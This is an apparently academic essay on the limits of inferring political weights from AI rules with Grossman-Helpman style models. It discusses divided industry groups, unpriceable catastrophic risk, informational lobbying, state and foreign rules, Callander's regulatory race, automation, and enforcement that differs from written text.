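A researcher who infers political weights from an AI rule has to assume that the groups, the government and the rule are simpler than they are. Six of these assumptions are especially problematic for AI, and the worked example helps show how much they matter. In the example, a safety rule set at level s costs developers 6s and compute providers 2s, and the public gains 12s − 5s². Equal weights give s = 0.4. If the two industries have the same weight, a rule of 0.2 implies that each industry's weight is 1.25 times the public's.

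### Companies in two groups, and groups that disagree

Grossman and Helpman's model gives each group one weight and one figure for its gains. This leaves few unknown weights and suits an industry whose firms mostly want the same tariff.

If a single company trained every frontier model and owned all the computing power, it would lose 8s from the safety rule, and a researcher could work out that its weight was 1.25. But the researcher couldn't tell whether the government favored developers or compute providers, because there would be only one set of losses. Google is fairly close to this case, and the shares and contracts that tie Anthropic to its compute providers bring other companies closer to it.

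Developers also disagree with each other. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) reports that Anthropic provided half of the $80 million raised by Public First Action, and that OpenAI's president helped fund the opposing network, Leading the Future.

Treating such companies as one group can produce a weight that none of them has. Suppose most developers together lose 8s from the safety rule, while one that already follows its requirements gains 2s because its rivals have to catch up, so developers as a group lose 6s. If the government gives the losing developers a weight of 1.25 and everyone else a weight of 1, it chooses s = 0.2. A researcher who knows that compute providers have a weight of 1 would calculate a weight of 1.33 for developers, more than any developer has. If instead the developer that gains had a weight of 1.5 and everyone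 else had a weight of 1, the government would choose s = 0.5, and the researcher would calculate 0.83, less than any developer has.

Giving each company its own weight would fix this, and the theory allows it, but estimating each extra weight requires another decision by the same government that divides the burden differently. For nine companies, a researcher would need at least nine such decisions and would have to know what each company gained or lost from each one.

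### Losses that nobody can price

The models assume that gains and losses can be added up in dollars and that officials know the amounts. Catastrophic risk from AI fits neither assumption. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Other researchers think the chance is close to zero.

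American agencies often value preventing one death at $10 million or more when they compare a rule's costs and benefits. At $10 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3,400 trillion. A rule that reduced the chance of everyone dying by one in 100,000 would then be worth $34 billion, and one that reduced it by one in a million would be worth $3.4 billion. Nobody can measure differences that small. If the rule cost the industry $10 billion, officials who believed the reduction was one in a million would reject it without favoring anyone. A researcher who believed it was one in 100,000 would conclude that the officials valued an industry dollar at more than 3.4 times a public one.

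The $10 million figure is also questionable here. Economists derive it from small risks to individuals, such as the extra pay people accept for dangerous jobs. It doesn't measure the harm of a whole country ending, or of losing everyone who would have lived later.

Developers would also suffer in a catastrophe, so the cost of complying with a safety rule overstates what they lose from it. Gan's model shows why they might race anyway. At the speed they race in the model, another month of delay would lower the cumulative hazard, a measure of total risk, by 0.083. Impatience and the danger that each developer imposes on the others could explain giving up a reduction of only 0.0075, less than a tenth of that. The desire to win a commercial prize first has to explain the rest. These numbers depend on the racing speed and level of risk that Gan assumed.

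If the safety rule in the worked example reduces developers' own risk by 1s, their net loss is 5s instead of 6s, and a rule of 0.2 implies an industry weight of 1.43 instead of 1.25. Leaving out the companies' own interest in safety therefore understates how much the government favors them.

Officials' own risk estimates, like those Cropper and her colleagues used for pesticides, would partly fix the problem. Without them, the estimate of the industry's weight could be too high or too low.

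### Influence without payment

In Grossman and Helpman's model, contributions are the only reason an industry's dollar counts for more than anyone else's. Other models treat lobbying mainly as a way to inform officials.

Suppose a safety test will cost a developer either $50 million or $10 million, and a legislator would grant an exemption only if the cost is $50 million. The developer would ask for an exemption either way, so the legislator learns nothing from the request. But if a serious campaign for the exemption costs $15 million, the developer would pay for it only if the test costs $50 million. The campaign is therefore credible evidence of the higher cost, even though the legislator receives none of the money. She may have given everyone's interests equal weight and granted the exemption because she learned that the test was expensive, so a researcher would be wrong to treat the $15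 million as the price of a favor.

Hall and Deardorff (2006), in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, offer another model, in which lobbyists give selected legislators policy information, political intelligence and labor. This helps natural allies achieve goals they already have rather than changing their minds. A senator with a few aides and dozens of issues can do more on AI if a company's lobbyists supply research and draft amendments. The weights she gives each side's interests don't change, but the company's side gets more of her time. If only one side can afford to provide this help, anyone inferring the weights from the resulting rule will overestimate that side's.

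The evidence doesn't clearly favor either informational theories of lobbying or theories based on the exchange of favors. Bombardini and Trebbi (2019), in *Empirical Models of Lobbying*, review research on both. Lobbyists tend to approach friendly politicians, and some researchers took this as support for the informational theories because those politicians don't need to be bribed. Foster (2021), in *Testing theories of lobbying*, replies that such patterns are too ambiguous to settle the question, and proposes instead studying how companies spread their lobbying across issues.

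Information may matter most when an agency fills in the details of a law. *Delegation and Lobbying* (2025) notes that few studies examine lobbying at this stage, although officials have a lot of discretion and rely heavily on industry's expertise. Tran and colleagues describe a survey of 115 former environmental regulators, who said they valued comments that contained data and technical recommendations. They also describe Love's study of 854 federal rules, which found that about two-thirds of agencies' citations of public comments came with no change to the binding text. An agency can therefore cite a company's evidence without acting on it. Love's explanation is that agencies cite comments partly to protect a rule in court.

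#### What governments need from developers

The US government has few people who can check what developers tell it. Dickinson cites a 2025 warning of a "severe shortage" of federal staff with AI expertise, which exists partly because the government pays too little to compete for specialists. Most of the lobbyists who could fill the gap work for companies. Wei and colleagues cite figures showing that the number of lobbyists working on AI more than doubled in 2023 and that industry had hired 85% of them.

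*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) lists safety tasks for which only a developer can take primary responsibility, such as making models harder to misuse and giving the government access to them before release for national security tests. A regulator can't do its job without models to test, so it has a reason to stay on good terms with developers.

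Governments also want AI companies to succeed for reasons unrelated to regulation. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that a government may depend on the companies it regulates for its own operations, for investment and for taxes. Nvidia lost roughly $1 trillion in market value in the days after Jensen Huang resigned, and Lau and colleagues report that Trump and Vice President Vance then pressed the board to bring him back. They may have been worried about the economy, or Trump may just have wanted to help a friend. The models leave out this kind of pressure because they include only companies lobbying officials.

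Developers also depend on governments, which can withhold contracts and export licenses. A government risks less by offending one developer if others can do the same work. This may help explain how the government could halt the launch of Anthropic's Fable model while generally supporting the industry.

Suppose the industries' weight of 1.25 comes entirely from the government's need for their help. A researcher using Grossman and Helpman's formula would attribute the weight to contributions and calculate that *a* is 4. The researcher would then predict that banning contributions would raise the safety rule from 0.2 to 0.4, but the ban would have no effect. Adão and colleagues' approach avoids this mistake because it assumes nothing about where the weights come from.

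### More than one government

The inverse method needs a single decision-maker who could have chosen a different rule. But many governments make AI rules, and each has to consider what the others will do.

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, then replaced it in May 2026 with a weaker one that relies mainly on giving people notice. EPIC, a privacy group, said the change removed many important safety and testing requirements. Broadband Breakfast reports that the state replaced the law before any court had ruled on lawsuits that Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department brought against it. Colorado's legislators may have wanted to avoid a court fight with the federal government, but a researcher who looked only at the new text could conclude that they had begun to favor developers.

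By contrast, Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, signed a broad AI law even though CCIA, the technology trade group, asked him that month to veto it. President Trump's order against state AI laws applied to both states, so it can't by itself explain why only one gave way.

CCIA counted 1,134 AI bills in state legislatures in 2025, of which 131 became law. Even with this many bills, the weights are hard to estimate because many of the bills have nothing to do with frontier AI and each legislature has its own weights.

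States also receive only part of the benefit from their safety laws, since a California law that prevents a catastrophe protects people in Ohio too. If California's legislators counted only their own residents, about one American in nine, the public's gain in the worked example would be far too small to justify any rule that imposed the full cost on companies in the state. A researcher who counted the benefit to the whole country would mistake their rejection of such a rule for a strong preference for industry. California still passed SB 53, perhaps because its legislators cared about people elsewhere or expected the law to cost companies very little.

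Rules made abroad can have a similar effect. Lancieri and colleagues describe the "Brussels effect", in which companies adopt a strict European rule worldwide because making two versions of a product costs too much. Apple did this with phone chargers. If European rules already led developers to test their models everywhere, an American law would add less, and we could infer little from inaction by Congress about how it values the public. Lancieri and colleagues doubt this will happen with AI, partly because companies can delay or avoid releasing models in Europe.

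Competition with China gives officials another reason to prefer weak rules. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, believes the perceived need to stay ahead of China limits how far democracies can slow AI development. In the worked example with equal weights, American officials will choose s = 0.2 if they think each unit of stringency reduces the country's advantage by 2. Developers benefit from this belief, so they have a reason to encourage it, and it may partly result from their influence. The obstacle can also be overcome. In 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to inspections of each other's missile sites.

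Grossman and Helpman extended their model in 1995 to two governments that compete or negotiate over tariffs. An AI version would need estimates of how China or the EU would respond to each possible American rule, which are much harder to get than trade figures. A researcher who ignores other governments will usually overestimate the industry's influence.

### Weights that change as the industry grows

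Researchers who combine decisions from several years have to assume the weights stayed the same. If an industry's weight was 1.5 in one year and 1.1 in another, a combined estimate of 1.3 would be wrong for both. The problem is worse if the rules change the weights, for instance by letting an industry grow.

*Regulating AI* (Callander, 2025) describes the regulation of a new industry as a race. Regulators don't yet know which rules are best, and for many harms they can learn this only by watching people use the technology. Meanwhile, the industry grows and becomes better able to block rules it dislikes. By the time regulators have learned enough, they may have lost the power to act.

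If regulators could learn about the harms in a laboratory, they could wait before letting the industry expand. Callander thinks such learning is rarely possible. Developers may already know about some harms, but they hope to profit from AI, so they have a reason not to disclose them.

Market size doesn't translate directly into political power in his account. An industry must be organized, and its power then depends on four things:

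- **Numbers:** how many votes there are in the industry and among the businesses connected to it.
- **Message:** how sympathetic the public is.
- **Money:** what the industry can spend.
- **Location:** whether its votes are in places that matter under the electoral system.

Callander also expects politics to affect the technology. The first companies in a market can lobby for standards that suit their own methods. Later companies then copy those methods to avoid a political fight, and better approaches may go untried.

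#### The race since April 2025

Callander's chapter dates from April 2025, and the AI industry has since become much richer. Two of its investors, the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, contributed $116 million in the 2026 election cycle, mainly to Republicans, according to Miller and colleagues.

The industry's message did badly over the same period. NDTV Profit reports that in an NBC exit poll for the 2026 election, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The question combined AI with data centres, so some of those voters may have been thinking mainly about their electricity bills.

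Location may also have hurt the industry, because data centres create opponents in the districts where they bring investment. Miller and colleagues describe how Democrats in Texas and Ohio used unease about data centres to defeat Republican incumbents in statewide races, though the national swing toward Democrats may have been enough to win those races without this issue. Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, according to Crowell & Moring, and those results are harder to attribute to a party's general popularity.

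Callander's warning that officials would lose control as the industry grew has not come true so far. Since he wrote, the Senate has rejected a ban on enforcing state AI laws, and California, New York and Connecticut have adopted new ones. Lau and colleagues report that Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act so it would override only weaker state laws. More than two dozen House members have formed an AI safety caucus to investigate incidents and report to Congress on their causes, which should help legislators learn faster.

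These events support his list of four sources better than his description of a race. An industry with more money and a worse message could have become weaker overall. But less than two years is a short test, and the industry has also had successes, such as the changes in Colorado. Its numbers could grow as more people own shares in AI companies or work for businesses that depend on them.

Little evidence supports or contradicts his prediction about incumbents. Trade groups objected to SB 53's exemption for small developers, as the prediction would suggest, but California kept the exemption.

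If officials expect the industry to grow stronger, they may adopt a stricter rule now than they otherwise would. A researcher who assumes officials consider only the present would then underestimate the industry's current weight.

#### Callander's two remedies

Callander's first remedy is to stop market power from becoming political power, for example by giving an independent agency control of AI regulation. Weakening the agency would then require Congress to pass a law, which usually takes 60 votes in the Senate. He would prefer a new agency, which would be harder for industry to capture. Failing that, he says legislators could decide in advance which existing agency is in charge, so that companies can't look for the friendliest one.

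His model for a new agency is the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which Congress created after the 2008 financial crisis. But even if an agency can survive a hostile Senate, a president may still be able to halt its work. In February 2025, the Trump administration ordered the bureau's staff to stop most of their work, without a vote in Congress.

The second remedy is to control how the industry is organized, without necessarily limiting its size. A government could keep the companies with the most money separate from those that employ many people and have a popular message. Callander hopes that rival companies would then also compete in politics and reveal useful information about the technology as they lobby against each other.

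AI companies have become more closely tied through ownership, as cloud companies and chip designers buy shares in developers. The industry is still politically divided, as the opposing election networks show, so common ownership hasn't yet produced a common position. It is less clear whether this division helps regulators learn the truth. Callander cites his own work with Li, which found that market competition makes it harder for regulators to learn what companies know about harms. Political competition would have to more than offset that effect for regulators to end up better informed.

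#### If AI replaces workers

Automation could also reduce the public's influence. Governments need people to work, pay taxes and serve in the military, and workers can go on strike. Most US federal revenue comes from taxes on personal incomes and payrolls. If AI systems did most of the work and a few companies paid most of the taxes, officials would have less reason to fear a strike and more reason to please the companies.

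Some researchers see a precedent in countries that depend on oil revenue, which tend to be less democratic, though others dispute that oil is the cause. *AI Behavioral Science* (2025) describes a model by Acemoglu and colleagues in which a society can share the gains from automation, regulate it or repress people who object. In the model, automation and repression reinforce each other. This may be because a government that can suppress protest has less need to protect workers from automation, and workers who lose their jobs to it have more reason to protest.

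People who lose their jobs to AI can still vote. Losing a job could also make them more willing to switch parties, which would raise the group's weight in models of probabilistic voting. The 2026 exit polls suggest that fear of AI can make voters more demanding well before mass unemployment. The premise that AI will weaken workers' bargaining power may also be wrong. *AI Behavioral Science* notes evidence that new AI technologies are both replacing workers and making them more productive, and people whose work becomes more valuable would gain bargaining power.

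Votes protect the public's influence only as long as elections remain free and officials obey the results. If governments respect elections partly because they need the public's cooperation, automation could weaken that protection too. This is plausible, but only if AI replaces far more labor than it has so far. If it does, political weights estimated from today's rules will overstate the public's future power.

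### Written rules and actual policy

Researchers usually measure a government's written rules because they are easy to find. This works for a tariff that customs officers collect on every shipment, but the text of an AI rule can be a poor guide to what companies have to do.

Much of the policy on chip exports is set through individual licenses. The written policy is to judge each application for Nvidia's H200 chips separately, so it gives very little indication of how many China can buy. According to a New York Times investigation summarized by Lau and colleagues, the Commerce Department approved about two dozen Chinese companies as buyers or server assemblers. Some had ties to companies the US government had blacklisted.

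The Commerce Department's investigation of Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore and a major Nvidia customer, shows how hard it is to identify influence over enforcement. Commerce agents spent months looking into suspected smuggling. Nvidia's lawyers then contacted them, and in late 2025 Commerce handed the case to the Justice Department. Commerce says it followed proper procedure. The lawyers' contact came before the transfer, as Dahl's conditions for influence require, but passing a case to prosecutors can also mean that it has become more serious. Commerce added Megaspeed to its list of restricted foreign companies only on 23 November 2026, after the scandal over Huang had brought the case to public attention.

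Lancieri and colleagues argue that a similar problem arose in Europe, where technology companies captured Ireland's privacy regulator and so avoided enforcement of the EU's data protection law. In such cases, an estimate of the industry's weight based on the written rule will be too low.

Voluntary commitments can cause the opposite error. Suppose a government passes no safety law but persuades developers to act as if s were 0.2. A researcher would infer from the missing law that the industries' weight was at least 1.5, but would infer 1.25 from the developers' behavior. The White House accord could cause this error if companies keep their promises.

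A rule's effect can also change while its text stays the same. Ball argues that many legal thresholds would not have covered reasoning models, which were plainly at the frontier but gain much of their ability from extra training after the main training run. A fixed threshold can also cover more companies, including smaller ones, as technology improves. He would regulate frontier companies as a whole instead of particular models.

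Ball also proposes letting developers opt to be certified by private bodies that the government would authorize and oversee. Certified companies would get protection from some lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. The private bodies' standards would determine most of what developers had to do, and a researcher who read only the statute would miss those standards.

This assumption is the easiest to correct, because researchers can collect licenses, fines and inspection reports. They will have to wait, though, because SB 53 has been in force for less than a year and the RAISE Act has not yet taken effect.

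### What a simple model can still do

Economists often defend simple models by pointing out that unrealistic assumptions can still produce good predictions. Even if every estimated weight is wrong, a model might correctly show which group a government favors most, or whether a change will make a rule stricter or weaker.

Some errors change only part of the ranking. For example, if officials doubt the benefits of every rule equally, developers and compute providers will both wrongly appear to have more influence than the public, but their order relative to each other will stay the same.

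The ranking can be wrong if officials doubt some dangers more than others. Suppose a government weights everyone equally and accepts the usual estimates of the benefits from chip export limits, but expects only 80% of the benefit from safety rules. In the earlier example with two rules, it would choose a safety rule of 0.2 and an export limit of 0.3. A researcher who believed in the full benefit of both would calculate a weight of 1.32 for developers and 1.05 for compute providers. The government would seem to favor developers when it was only more worried about China than about accidents. This is realistic, since officials have dealt with military rivals for much longer than with AI.

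Predictions about the direction of change are more reliable. In the worked example, raising the cost to industry makes the government choose a weaker rule whatever the exact weights are, until it chooses no rule at all. But a researcher has to know whether a company gains or loses from the rule, because giving more influence to a company that gains makes the rule stricter. The direction is also unclear when two things change at once. In 2026, the industry spent more on politics while the public became more worried about AI, and predicting the combined effect would require the weights, which nobody can estimate.

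Predicting the direction correctly isn't strong evidence for the model either, since Imai and colleagues simulated an economy without any payments and it still fitted the model. Because policy usually stays the same, predicting no change every time would also often be right.

The FRONTIER Act could provide a fairer test. The rewritten bill would expand reporting of safety incidents and require audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Before Congress votes on amendments, researchers could record which companies each one would help or hurt, which of those companies had organized, and what result the model predicts. They could then compare the model's accuracy with that of a simpler rule, such as predicting that every amendment without the committee chair's support will fail.
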